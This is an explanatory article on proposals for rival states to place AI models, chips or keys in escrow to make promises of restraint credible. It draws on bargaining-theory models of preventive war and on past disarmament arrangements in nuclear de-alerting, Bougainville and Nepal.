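# Escrow of AI capabilities as a commitment between rival states

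## What escrow between rival states is and what problem it addresses

Escrow of AI capabilities is a proposed way for one state to back a promise to another about how it will use AI. The state would place something it needs, such as an AI model or the chips that run it, under third-party or joint control, so that breaking the promise becomes slower, costlier or impossible. No states have such an arrangement for AI.

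The proposal addresses a situation in which one of two rival states is about to gain a large lead in AI, perhaps large enough to design new weapons, disable the other's computer networks or threaten its nuclear forces. The other state can see this coming and has to decide how to respond while it still can. It might attack the leader's data centres and risk a wider war, or it might race and deploy AI systems with fewer checks than it would otherwise want. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) raise both dangers for the case where the United States is the leader. Patell works at the research organisation GovAI, and Guest at another, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, possibly to the point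 where governments delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI.

The leader would rather avoid all this and may have no wish to conquer anybody. It can promise not to, but the rival has to judge that promise now, before the leader becomes much stronger and decides whether to keep it. The leader therefore cannot easily make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe will be kept when the time comes.

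### Why a promise may not be enough

The standard account of this difficulty is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars destroy things, so two states that foresee roughly how a war would end could both do better by agreeing on a similar outcome without fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to do this. They may hide or misrepresent their strength and resolve, or they may face a commitment problem, in which both prefer some deal to war, but at least one would have reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it.

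A shift in power creates this situation. Powell (2006) models it in *War as a Commitment Problem*, and invented numbers can illustrate the model. Suppose that everything the two states dispute, now and in future, is worth 100, and that a war would destroy a fifth of it. Today each state has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each. A split of 55 for the rising state and 45 for the declining one would leave both better off than war. Next year, the rising state's chance of winning goes up to 90 per cent. Fighting is then worth 72 to it, so it has no reason to accept 55 and will ask for at least 72. The declining state, which could expect only 8 from a war by then, will give way and keep 28 at most.

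The declining state can foresee this. It compares the 40 it can expect from war now with the 28 it can expect from peace later, and it attacks, even though both sides would have done better with a split of 55 and 45. The rising state could offer it everything for the one year before the shift, but one year's benefits are small compared with those of all the years after.

In Powell's model, if both states care enough about the future, war follows whenever Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. The same rise need not lead to war if it is spread over many rounds of bargaining.

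This problem arises even though neither state is mistaken or especially greedy. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack. The leading state's sincere good intentions are therefore only a partial remedy, and Patell and Guest point out that those intentions can change, since governments change and great power may alter the people who hold it.

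Fearon's example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but Fearon writes that such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He argues that this fear probably made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

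The same article contains the basic idea behind escrow. A state that can transfer or limit the sources of its new strength may benefit from doing so, because it may avoid being attacked. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. Under this practice, a power that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes of war to the approach of superintelligence and puts most weight on the commitment problem.

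### Whether AI could give a decisive strategic advantage

The severity of the problem depends partly on how large a lead in AI could become. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements from people who think AI could confer one. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, thought it plausible that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI began to accelerate its own development rapidly. He expected the resulting military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents.

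Nuclear weapons are the main reason for doubt. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, set out the argument in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If a state can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, its rivals cannot safely push it on matters such as its territory or its government's survival, however far ahead they are in other respects. To remove that protection, the leading state would have to destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks used to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Submarines make the arsenal very hard to destroy. Seawater blocks radar, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and a single surviving boat could carry as many as 200 warheads. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare in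 March 2025, also found it "far from obvious" that advanced AI could defeat such forces, though they allowed that it might hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the cost of countering these arsenals has protected them more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI takes over most of the engineering and the interceptor falls to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for each missile, missile defence becomes economical. The same savings would buy radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The interceptor example needs a hundredfold cut, however, since a tenfold one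 would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

The argument against a decisive advantage looks fairly strong if progress is gradual enough for the weaker side to respond with decoys, jamming and more launchers. It is much weaker if progress is very fast, and Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI and found nobody confident of predicting how this would go. There may also be no single threshold to watch for. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the size of a US lead in superintelligence matters, and that China would probably be safe from disempowerment if its own systems stayed nearly as good.

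The rival can act without settling this dispute. A government may prefer to strike early even if it thinks a decisive advantage is only possible, which is why Patell and Guest base their case on perceived threats. Pimpale expects states that doubt their deterrents to enlarge their arsenals, shorten their decision times and target their adversaries' AI and chip industries, all before anyone has built the feared weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the worry spreading to every nuclear power, since each must assume a higher risk of losing its warheads and submarines once better intelligence makes them easier to find.

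A rival's doubt can also help the leader. The rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader will get one, and whether the leader would use it to destroy other states. Patell and Guest argue that such a rival needs less reassurance to hold back from war than one that is certain of all three. If the rival also expects to catch up eventually, the reassurance has to last only until then. An imperfect escrow could be worth having under these conditions.

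Escrow makes sense only for a leading nation that takes the threat of preventive war seriously, because such a nation gains something from the treaty too. Pimpale objects that a leader has no incentive to sign a treaty from which only the laggard gains, and this is true of a leader that feels safe.

### What a state could put in escrow

In a house sale, the buyer often pays the price to an agent whom neither side controls. The agent passes the money to the seller once the seller has transferred the house, and returns it if the sale falls through, so neither party has to trust the other with both the house and the money. In escrow generally, someone other than the owner at least partly controls a thing of value, and the owner gets it back, releases it or loses it under agreed conditions. The thing held is the deposit, and the depositor is the state that places it and whose conduct it is meant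 to bind. The custodian, which holds the deposit, may be another state, an organisation, a joint body of the two rivals, or a device that acts only on instructions both have approved. Two nuclear powers have no court to enforce their agreement as the parties to a house sale do, so the arrangement has to work even when the depositor would ignore a ruling.

What a state could deposit depends on how AI systems work. A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Developers find these numbers through training, in which they run huge quantities of data through specialised chips and adjust the weights little by little until the model performs well. "Compute" means both the chips and the calculation they perform. Training takes a great deal of compute, and Pruet and colleagues report that the largest models at the start of 2026 had taken more than ten billion times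 as much as the largest models of 2010.

Once training ends, a model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model to work on questions, software or research. Models solve many hard problems only if they can calculate for a long time before they answer, so a state with few chips gets less out of the same weights. Copying the file, however, costs almost nothing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the cost of one training run over millions of copies of a system.

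Weights and chips have opposite strengths as deposits. Weights are compact and very valuable, but a depositor can hand over one copy and keep another. Chips can't be copied like files, but they are bulky, they age, and their owner wants to go on using them. A state could also deposit keys, meaning either the secret numbers that decrypt a set of weights or the digital permissions that a suitably built chip needs to keep working. It could deposit money too, though money may mean little to a state that AI has made far richer. For every kind of deposit, the reconstitution time matters, meaning how long the depositor would need to regain or replace it. Locking up a model does not restrain a state for long if it has the chips and staff to train another in a few months.

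### Lock, bond and conditional transfer

Escrow has three possible effects on a state that wants to break its word, and the invented numbers from Powell's model help distinguish them. The deal gave the rising state 55, but its new strength could bring it 72, so it was tempted to break the deal.

A lock prevents the depositor from using the deposit without the other side's consent, or at least without its knowledge. If the locked AI would have raised the leader's chance of winning from 60 to 90 per cent, then fighting without it is worth 48 to the leader, which is less than the deal is worth. A lock that only reveals use is less effective, because the warning helps only if the rival still has time to respond. The clearest designs come from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, proposed mechanisms on AI chips that would enforce agreed rules. *International Security Applications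 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a mutual veto in which each bloc of states could disable much of the other's AI compute through operating licences, which are signed permissions that expire unless renewed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests chips that require several states' approval for large new training runs.

With a bond, the depositor can still break the agreement and keeps the day-to-day use of what it deposited, but it loses the deposit if it reneges. The leader in the example gains 17 by reneging, so the bond has to be worth more than 17 to it at that moment. A real deposit would be harder to size, because the leader's wealth and its temptation may both have grown by then. Patell and Guest's most developed suggestion is a bond in which the United States would house a significant number of its AI chips in a jurisdiction over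 which it has little control. It would go on using them remotely, and that jurisdiction could seize or destroy them after a breach. Losing the chips would also reduce the state's ability to press its advantage, so this arrangement is not purely a bond.

A conditional transfer strengthens the victim by having the custodian pass the deposit to the rival if a stated condition occurs, such as an attack by the depositor. If the deposit is the leader's best model and the transfer brings the odds back to even, fighting is worth only 40 to the leader. For this to work, the rival must receive the model in time and have the chips to run it. The rival also gains a motive to allege breaches that never happened. The closest design in the flexHEG work has no such condition, because the leader would share a model with other states' chips from the start and could never withdraw it. The recipients could use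 the model privately but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. This resembles Fearon's "compensation", with access to a model in place of territory.

### Where the idea stands

Patell and Guest discuss escrow for about a page of their paper, under the heading "Speculative Mechanisms". They ask when the United States would get its deposit back, how much it would have to put in, and what would stop a far stronger United States from taking the deposit back by force, and they offer partial answers to each. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such a surrender of sovereignty today, and they are not sure it should. They claim only that the idea deserves study in case the danger of preventive war becomes acute. They also cite a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues, which discusses a similar use of chips in the context of verifying international agreements.

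Some locks and transfers would also need hardware that does not exist yet. Patell and Guest quote the flexHEG researchers' estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop. A bond of ordinary chips in a foreign data centre could come sooner, but it would leave the depositor in the lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place.

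## How large a deposit must be to change a state's choice

Patell and Guest use a short game, adapted from Fearon's and Powell's models, to work out how much a state would have to deposit. In the game, State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. State B can't stop this peacefully, but it can still attack first.

State A is either restrained or aggressive. A restrained A would gain nothing by using its advantage to end state B's independence, whereas an aggressive A would gain V_D. A knows which type it is, but B knows only how likely each type is. A moves first and deposits an amount m, which may be zero. B sees the deposit and decides whether to attack. If B attacks, each side loses c and the game ends. If B waits, A gets its advantage and chooses whether to use it. If A uses it, B loses V_B, which is larger than c, so B would rather fight now than submit later. If A holds back,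 peace continues and both sides get zero.

Suppose that war would lose each side 100, and that an aggressive A would gain 300 by dominating B, which would lose 500. If A deposits nothing, B loses 100 by attacking and risks losing 500 by waiting. B therefore does better to attack if it thinks the chance that A is aggressive is above 20 per cent. B may attack even a restrained A, because it can't tell that A is restrained.

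### Why money spent in advance proves nothing

If A is restrained, it might try to show this by spending heavily, for example on a vast aid programme. Economists call such spending a sunk cost because the money is gone whatever A does later. The table compares A's payoffs from this spending with its payoffs from a deposit of the same size.

| What happens | A has spent m | A has deposited m |
|---|---|---|
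| B attacks | −c − m | −c − m |
| A is restrained and uses its advantage | −m | −m |
| A is aggressive and uses its advantage | V_D − m | V_D − m |
| A holds back | −m | 0 |

Suppose B will attack unless A has spent m. A restrained A would pay up to 100, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive A would pay up to 400, because it avoids the same war and then gains 300 from domination. An aggressive A would therefore pay any sum that a restrained A would, so B learns nothing from the spending about which type it faces. Patell and Guest find the same for costs that A would bear later regardless of its conduct.

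Spending in advance can work in ordinary deterrence, where a state wants to look willing to fight. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) model a defender that burns money, for instance on military exercises, to show its resolve. If it burns enough, an unresolved defender will not copy it, because the resolved defender values the territory more and so gains more from being believed. With AI, by contrast, the aggressive state gains most from being believed.

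Sawada and colleagues also describe a much less expensive signal. Before a state knows how resolved it will be, it could fix by law or algorithm which public action it will take at each level of resolve. Even an action that required a tiny expense could then signal its resolve. This method would be hard to adapt to restraint, because the law or algorithm would have to identify a government's intentions correctly, and an aggressive government would do its best to disguise them.

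### A deposit that the state can lose

A deposit differs from spent money only in the last row of the table, where A holds back and either recovers the deposit or goes on using it. That difference is enough to change A's choice. If an aggressive A has deposited 200, it can lose the deposit, take the 300 and still gain 100. If it has deposited 300, it gains nothing by breaking its word, and Patell and Guest assume that it then holds back. They therefore require m to be at least V_D.

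Schelling (1980) makes the same point about penalties in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In one of his examples, a player would gain 2 by going back on a commitment. A penalty smaller than 2 would not change what the player does, so it would only be a self-inflicted loss.

Both types of A make a deposit of 300. An aggressive A would prefer domination, but the deposit rules that out, and refusing to deposit would bring a war in which it loses 100. A restrained A also wants to avoid the war and expects to lose nothing. B therefore learns nothing about which type it faces, but it no longer needs to, because both types will hold back. Sawada and colleagues describe a parallel in deterrence, where a large enough penalty for backing down makes even a defender that lacked resolve fight.

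An aggressive A may also fear that B will catch up if A leaves its advantage unused. If A expects to lose 50 this way, the deposit must be 350. If it expects to lose more than the 100 that a war would cost, no deposit can keep the peace. A would make a deposit smaller than 400 and then break its promise, and it would refuse a larger one and fight. In Patell and Guest's model, a deposit reveals A's type only in this case, and it does so through a war.

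In the model, a public promise works like a deposit, with lost reputation taking the place of m. Patell and Guest doubt that the loss would be large enough. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if their own country gains, and a state that dominates the others may not care what they think. A deposit is attractive because A loses something material whether or not anybody disapproves.

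### Undetected breaches, recovered deposits and mistakes

In the analysis so far, A always loses its deposit if it breaks the agreement. Two extensions that are not in Patell and Guest's appendices relax this assumption.

The first extension is a chance q that A takes the deposit back by force. A then expects to lose only (1 − q)m. The second is a chance d that anyone detects the breach in the first place. (In Powell's formula d stood for something else, the share of the prize that war destroys.) With both extensions, the deposit deters an aggressive A only if

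d(1 − q)m ≥ V_D.

If V_D is 300, q is 0.4 and d is 0.8, A expects to lose 48 per cent of what it deposited. The deposit then has to be 625, more than twice V_D.

The required deposit grows quickly as these chances get worse, and powerful AI might help A hide a breach and seize the deposit. If q rises to 0.8 and d falls to 0.5, A expects to lose only a tenth of its deposit, so the deposit must be 3,000. Better detection and a safer custodian may therefore do more for B than a larger deposit.

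A large deposit also creates a risk for an honest depositor, which might lose it by mistake. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, surveys game-theoretic work on pledges of this kind and finds that such a risk limits how much a party will agree to pledge. The example can show where the limit lies. Let e be the chance that the custodian wrongly confiscates the deposit of a state that kept its word. Good behaviour no longer fully protects the deposit, so the condition becomes

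(d(1 − q) − e)m ≥ V_D.

If e is 5 per cent, the deposit must rise from 625 to about 700. An honest A then expects to lose about 35 through error, which is still better than a war that costs 100. If e is 12 per cent, the deposit must be about 833 and the expected loss reaches 100, so A gains nothing by taking part. Above 12 per cent, any deposit large enough to deter an aggressive state is too large for an honest one to accept.

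### What makes a good hostage

Being able to lose something can be an advantage. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling cites a company's "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend to it. He also imagines a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner could confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling mentions a state that is about to acquire an unbeatable surprise-attack weapon and may want to renounce it, if it can find a way, before a desperate enemy strikes first.

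Rulers used to solve such problems by exchanging hostages. Schelling described a modern version in which every American five-year-old would attend kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one left. He thought this would rule out an American nuclear attack, but he was not sure the Russians would be convinced. Neither side can see what the other values, so a king who sends his daughter to his enemy's court may be unable to prove that he doesn't dislike her. B likewise has to judge what the deposit is worth to A's leaders, who have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

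Schelling also compares the nuclear "balance of terror" to a total exchange of hostages. Each side's weapons can already reach the other's population, so neither has to hand over actual hostages. The comparison holds only while neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. If AI gave one state a reliable missile defence, that state would in effect take back its hostages, and a deposit would have to replace some of the leverage B had lost.

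The economist Oliver Williamson brought hostages into the study of contracts. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), he distinguished commitments that support an alliance or an exchange from threats made in a rivalry. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he separated a hostage's value to the giver, which keeps the giver honest, from its value to the holder, which can tempt the holder to contrive a breach or find a technicality and keep the hostage. In his illustration, a king who loves two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage does better to offer the ugly one, because the other court will be less eager to keep her.

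A good deposit is worth a great deal to its giver and little to anyone else. Raub's example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. Leaving early would be expensive for the employee, but the employer gains nothing from the house and so has no reason to provoke the employee into leaving. A deposit of 625 that B could use would give B a strong motive to accuse A falsely. If a custodian held the deposit and could destroy it but not use it, B would lose most of that motive.

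Williamson also describes a case in which the holder should value the hostage fully. A supplier buys special equipment to fill an order that the buyer may cancel. If the supplier would receive something worth as much as the wasted equipment after a cancellation, it can safely offer a lower price. Raub similarly finds that a hostage must compensate its holder when things are likely to go wrong even without bad faith. Between rival states, money would hardly compensate B for losing its independence. A conditional transfer could, but it also tempts B to allege breaches, so it needs a more trustworthy judge of breaches than a bond does.

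### When the depositor becomes richer

By the time A is tempted to break its word, AI may have increased both A's wealth and the value of domination. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose A deposits 300 in money when domination is also worth 300, and A's economy and the value of domination then both grow fourfold. Domination is now worth 1,200, but the deposit is still worth 300. A could deposit 1,200 at the start, but that might be more than any government could persuade its public to give up.

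Patell and Guest offer two speculative remedies. One is to deposit something that AI cannot make abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Growth would not reduce their value as it reduces the value of money. But artefacts seem a weak deterrent to a state with a decisive advantage, because a government willing to subjugate another country may not care much about losing them. B also can't check how much A's leaders value them, which is the same problem as with the king's daughter.

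The other remedy is a deposit that grows with A's economy. In a similar example from Schelling's essay on bargaining, two donors each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives as much, but each suspects that the other will cheat. If they split the gifts into small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. A growing deposit would likewise let A begin with a modest sum, and a missed instalment would be a warning to B.

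If A builds up its deposit in instalments, it could stop adding to it once B is too weak to respond. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar problem in a technology race where the leader might pay the laggard to stay out. The payments fail because a leader that is far enough ahead no longer needs to buy the laggard off, and the laggard, foreseeing this, refuses the deal at the start. A would therefore have to complete the deposit before its advantage became decisive, and the total would have to match what domination will be worth by then. Instalments spread out the burden and give B some warning, but they do not reduce the total required.

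### When the depositor's leaders change

A's intentions may change as well as its wealth. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They let p be the chance that a restrained A becomes aggressive before it has to choose. B then expects to lose pV_B by waiting and c by attacking, so it waits only if

p ≤ c/V_B.

In the example, c/V_B is 100 divided by 500, so B attacks if it thinks a change of heart is more than 20 per cent likely. B tolerates more doubt if war would be worse for it. If c were 400, as it might be in a nuclear war, B would attack only if it thought the chance exceeded 80 per cent.

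This condition is stricter than necessary if the deposit is large enough, because it assumes that A will certainly attack B's independence if it turns aggressive. A deposit of 300 restrains an aggressive government that values domination at 300, whether that government was in office from the start or arrived later. New leaders matter only if they would gain more from domination than they would lose. A government that valued domination at 500, for example, would still be 200 ahead after losing the deposit.

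The relevant p is therefore the chance that whoever governs A at the time will value domination more than the deposit. Suppose B thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that this government will value domination at 300 or less, a 20 per cent chance that it will value it at 500, and a 10 per cent chance that it will value it at 2,000. If A is certain to lose its deposit after a breach, a deposit of 300 leaves a 30 per cent chance of domination, and B attacks. Raising the deposit to 500 reduces the chance to 10 per cent, which is low enough for B to wait, so A does not have to deposit the 2,000 needed to restrain the most ambitious government B can imagine.

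New leaders may also care less about the deposit. A revolutionary government might not mind losing money held abroad or treasures that its predecessors revered. Chips are probably less exposed to this risk than artefacts, because any government would need them in order to rule or to fight.

### Why a lock has to pass a different test

If A's leaders put an enormous value on domination, there may be no deposit large enough to change their choice. A lock avoids this problem because it does not rely on A's fear of loss, so the market value of the deposit hardly matters.

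A lock works if the reconstitution time, which is how long A would need to rebuild what it locked up, is longer than B needs to notice the rebuilding and respond. Suppose A has locked up its best model and would need nine months to train another. If B notices after two months and needs four more to protect itself, it has three months to spare. If B needs eight more months to protect itself, A finishes first and the lock has failed, however valuable the model was.

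B also needs a useful way to respond to a warning. In a discussion of surprise attack, Schelling argues that the value of a warning "depends on what we can do if we do get warning". A country can put its bombers in the air or move its people underground, but only for a while, and an enemy that sees this may wait until the fuel runs out. He also warns against striking first on ambiguous evidence, because a false alarm would then start the war. B would therefore do best with a response that it can sustain for a long time and reverse if it was mistaken, such as dispersing its missile launchers or restarting its own AI programme.

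Restarting the programme helps only if B is still close enough to compete. In the technology-sharing deals that Stafford and Trager favour, the leader gives the laggard some of its discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Because the laggard keeps learning, it can still threaten to race again, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. A lock could also benefit from such sharing, since a rival years behind may be unable to do anything useful with nine months' notice.

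A lock also has a version of the power shift problem. If better methods cut the time A needs to train a replacement from nine months to five, B no longer has the six months it needs to respond, even though the deposit is unchanged. The two states would have to revise the lock as AI improved, either by locking up more of what A needs for training or by helping B respond faster.

A state could also combine a lock with a bond. If the lock reduced the value of A's advantage from 300 to 120, the bond needed would fall from 625 to 250, assuming the same chances of detection and recovery as before.

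## Earlier escrows between adversaries

Governments and armed groups have sometimes given up sole control of weapons, money or nuclear material because an enemy would not take their word. None of them was trying to offset a decisive strategic advantage, but their experience shows that people steal from the store, keep back part of the deposit or build a substitute. The game in the previous section assumed that the deposit was always complete and that nobody could replace it.

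### Warheads stored away from their missiles

Stansfield Turner, an American admiral who ran the CIA under President Carter, published a plan in 1997 for what he called "strategic escrow". The United States and Russia then each had about 8,000 nuclear warheads ready for use. Turner feared an accidental launch or a theft from Russia's decaying nuclear forces, and he thought arms treaties were far too slow a remedy.

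In *A US Initiative to Cage the Nuclear Genie* (1997), Turner proposed that the United States act first, with the president ordering about 1,000 warheads off their launchers and into storage some distance away. Russian observers would count the warheads going in, track whether anyone moved them, and hold surprise inventories. They could also check the emptied launchers for substitute warheads. If Russia followed suit, further rounds would bring each side down to about 1,000 ready warheads within a few years. The two countries would then negotiate with the other nuclear powers about putting the rest into storage too.

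Turner thought the early rounds needed no treaty, since a president can change the readiness of the armed forces by order. President George H. W. Bush had done something similar in September 1991, when he withdrew most tactical nuclear weapons from ships and forward bases, and the Soviet Union responded with similar steps nine days later. Each country would also keep all its warheads, intact and in its own possession, so neither would have fewer than the other at any point.

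Strategic escrow was a weak restraint because the observers could not stop a government from withdrawing its warheads. Turner's *The Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2001) stressed that they would have "no control over the situation". Turner's *A New Nuclear Triad* (1998) described two difficulties that the government would still face. The observers would raise the alarm, which would give diplomats a chance to intervene, and reassembling ready weapons would probably take three to four days.

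Three or four days is a very short reconstitution time, but it could have been enough, because observers at the storage site would notice a withdrawal almost at once and the other side could start putting its own warheads back. Turner's estimates of the delay varied, and in 1997 he had expected "days or weeks". The proposed distance between warheads and missiles also grew. Salon's *A Pretty Scary Situation* (1997) described warheads stored near the missiles, while Turner suggested 200 miles in 1998 and at least 300 in 2001.

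### Why nobody adopted strategic escrow

Before President Clinton met President Yeltsin in Moscow in September 1998, Turner wrote to Clinton urging him to raise the plan. Turner described the letter in *One Way to Summit Success* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1998), arguing that escrow would give both presidents a success while the START II treaty was stuck in the Russian parliament. In February 2001 he was still presenting escrow as a proposal, now to a new administration.

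By then Turner saw two obstacles. One was American missile defence, which Russia and China feared would let the United States attack or coerce them without risk. Turner thought this fear unreasonable because no defence would be perfect. The other was the American doctrine of using nuclear weapons first in some circumstances. He argued that the government would not agree to cut its arsenal to a few hundred warheads as long as the armed forces had to be ready for first use.

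Bailey and Barish (1998) wrote *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. De-alerting means deliberately increasing the time needed to launch a weapon. They found that the US government had little inclination to do it. They also reported that Russia opposed removing warheads because separated warheads would be harder to protect and the arrangement would cost more.

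Their main objection was that storage would make a surprise attack more attractive. Unlike submarines at sea, a few storage sites are easy to find, and an enemy might cripple American retaliation by hitting them with only a few weapons. A submarine without warheads would have to collect them in port, which might already have been destroyed. Spreading the warheads over many sites would reduce this danger but make them much more expensive to guard.

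This objection is weak against Turner's first step, which would have left about 7,000 American warheads on their launchers, but much stronger against his final goal of having no ready warheads anywhere. Turner believed that the prospect of losing even one city would deter an American president, so a small surviving force would be enough. But with every warhead in storage, a country might not be sure that even a small force would survive.

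Bailey and Barish also worried about how governments would behave in a crisis. Each side might practise re-arming quickly for fear that the other would be faster, and cut corners on safety. Or a government might leave its warheads in storage too long, because taking them out would look like preparation for war. Its rival would then have a reason to strike while the government hesitated.

Bailey and Barish also expected the host to treat the foreign observers as "enemy agents" in a crisis and restrict their access, which would make the crisis worse. This is a problem for any lock that works mainly by giving warning. Expelling the observers is a warning, but an ambiguous one, since a frightened government might expel them as readily as an aggressive one.

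The last difficulty was that observers could count the warheads in a storage site but could not prove that the owner had no duplicates elsewhere. The owner might also be able to remount warheads secretly, even under continuous monitoring. Turner accepted that a country could in theory store elaborate fakes, though he expected new technical devices to expose them. He thought a full count was unnecessary while thousands of warheads remained on missiles. Once each side was down to about 1,000, he wrote, the number outside storage would become important.

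A later proposal, *Lock them Up* (Podvig and Serrat, 2017), avoids some of this counting. Russia and the United States would store their shorter-range nuclear weapons in Europe at a few central facilities. Inspectors would visit the bases from which the weapons could be used and confirm that no warheads were there. They would never enter the storage facilities or learn how many warheads were inside. Inspectors can use more tools at the bases because there are no secret weapon designs there to expose. The method cannot detect warheads hidden at uninspected sites.

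In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), Kristensen and McKinzie argued that states could de-alert in a secure and stable way. They called the fear that de-alerting would cause instability "deeply rooted in Cold War thinking."

Governments have adopted the storage part of Turner's idea, but not the foreign observers. Bush took American bombers off alert in 1991 and put their bombs and cruise missiles in storage, which Bailey and Barish attribute to cost and safety. According to Podvig and Serrat, neither Russia nor the United States kept its shorter-range weapons mounted from day to day in 2017. Both countries could accept a delay in using some of their weapons, but neither let the other watch its storage sites, which would have turned the delay into a commitment.

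### Two keys for the guns of Bougainville

In the 1980s and 1990s, a war over natural resources and independence killed some 15,000 people on Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, according to the United Nations (*Following 15 June Inauguration of Bougainville's Autonomous Government*, 2005). Under the 2001 peace agreement, two local armed groups locked up their guns in return for political change. The Bougainville Revolutionary Army had fought for independence, and the Bougainville Resistance Force had fought against it.

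Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* reproduces the plan, which had three stages. Fighters first handed their weapons to unit commanders, who stored them in containers that the UN sealed. The commanders then moved the weapons to larger containers at a few central places. Each larger container had two locks. The commander held the key to one and the UN mission held the key to the other, so neither could unlock the container alone. In the third stage, the parties would decide what to do with the weapons. The plan forbade anyone to reissue them in the meantime.

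Constitutional amendments gave the armed groups a reason to take part. Papua New Guinea's parliament passed amendments that would give Bougainville its own government and guarantee a referendum with independence as an option, but they would take effect only when the UN verified that the weapons were in double-locked containers. The former rebels therefore did not have to give up their guns for a mere promise of legislation, and the government did not have to grant autonomy before any guns were locked away.

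A UN official told the UN Security Council's *4881st meeting* (2003) that the two groups had put more than 1,900 weapons into 16 containers and 68 trunks by the middle of 2003. The New Zealand broadcaster RNZ reported that people had forced open six containers at five places and taken 212 guns, when former fighters had surrendered just over 1,600. After several thefts, the parties began double-locking the smaller containers as well. In March 2003, a report by the United Nations (2003) said that about 95 stolen weapons were still missing.

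One armed group, the Me'ekamui Defence Force, never took part. Its leader, Francis Ona, refused to store its weapons and kept roadblocks around the territory it controlled. The other Bougainville parties suspected that former fighters linked to the force had helped take weapons from the containers, and the UN thought the force was trying to acquire more.

The UN therefore had to decide whether the second stage was complete, knowing that many guns were still outside the containers. Noel Sinclair, who headed the mission, explained the decision at the UN Security Council's *4805th meeting* (2003). The agreement did not say how many weapons were enough, so his staff travelled round the island and asked people whether they felt safe. People knew that former fighters, criminals and Ona's supporters still had guns, but they wanted the process to go ahead. Sinclair certified the second stage at the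 end of July 2003. Papua New Guinea's representative defended the method at the same meeting, saying that nobody had a reliable estimate of how many weapons there were to begin with.

Later that year, the two groups agreed that the weapons should be destroyed. By May 2005, the UN had counted 2,016 weapons in containers and seen 1,896 of them destroyed, along with 155 others it had collected. The thefts continued almost to the end. RNZ reported that somebody stole 50 guns from a container the night before they were due to be destroyed, a few days before Bougainville elected its first autonomous government. The election went ahead, and Bougainville held its referendum in 2019.

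The deposit was never complete. *Bougainville Referendum Explained* lists weapons that remained outside the plan, including those of the Me'ekamui factions, guns probably brought in from Solomon Islands, and Second World War weapons that people had dug up. The settlement survived partly because Ona's force generally respected the peace, though it stayed outside the process, and partly because a few hundred hidden rifles could not give anyone control of the island. The UN could not have been so relaxed about the missing weapons if a single one had been enough to overturn the agreement.

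### One key and an alarm in Nepal

Nepal's government and its Maoist rebels used a different arrangement when they ended their civil war in 2006. The Maoists stored their weapons in containers at the camps where their fighters lived and kept the keys. UN monitors registered the weapons, fitted the containers with alarms and watched them round the clock. The Nepalese army agreed to store an equal number of its own weapons under similar monitoring.

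A Maoist commander could open a container at any time, but not without the UN knowing. This arrangement was closer to Turner's plan than to the double locks of Bougainville. The Maoists gave up less than they would have under a double lock, which would have left them nearly defenceless if the army had attacked and the UN had refused to turn its key. The army's matching deposit also made the arrangement easier for the Maoists to accept, though the army had many more weapons left outside.

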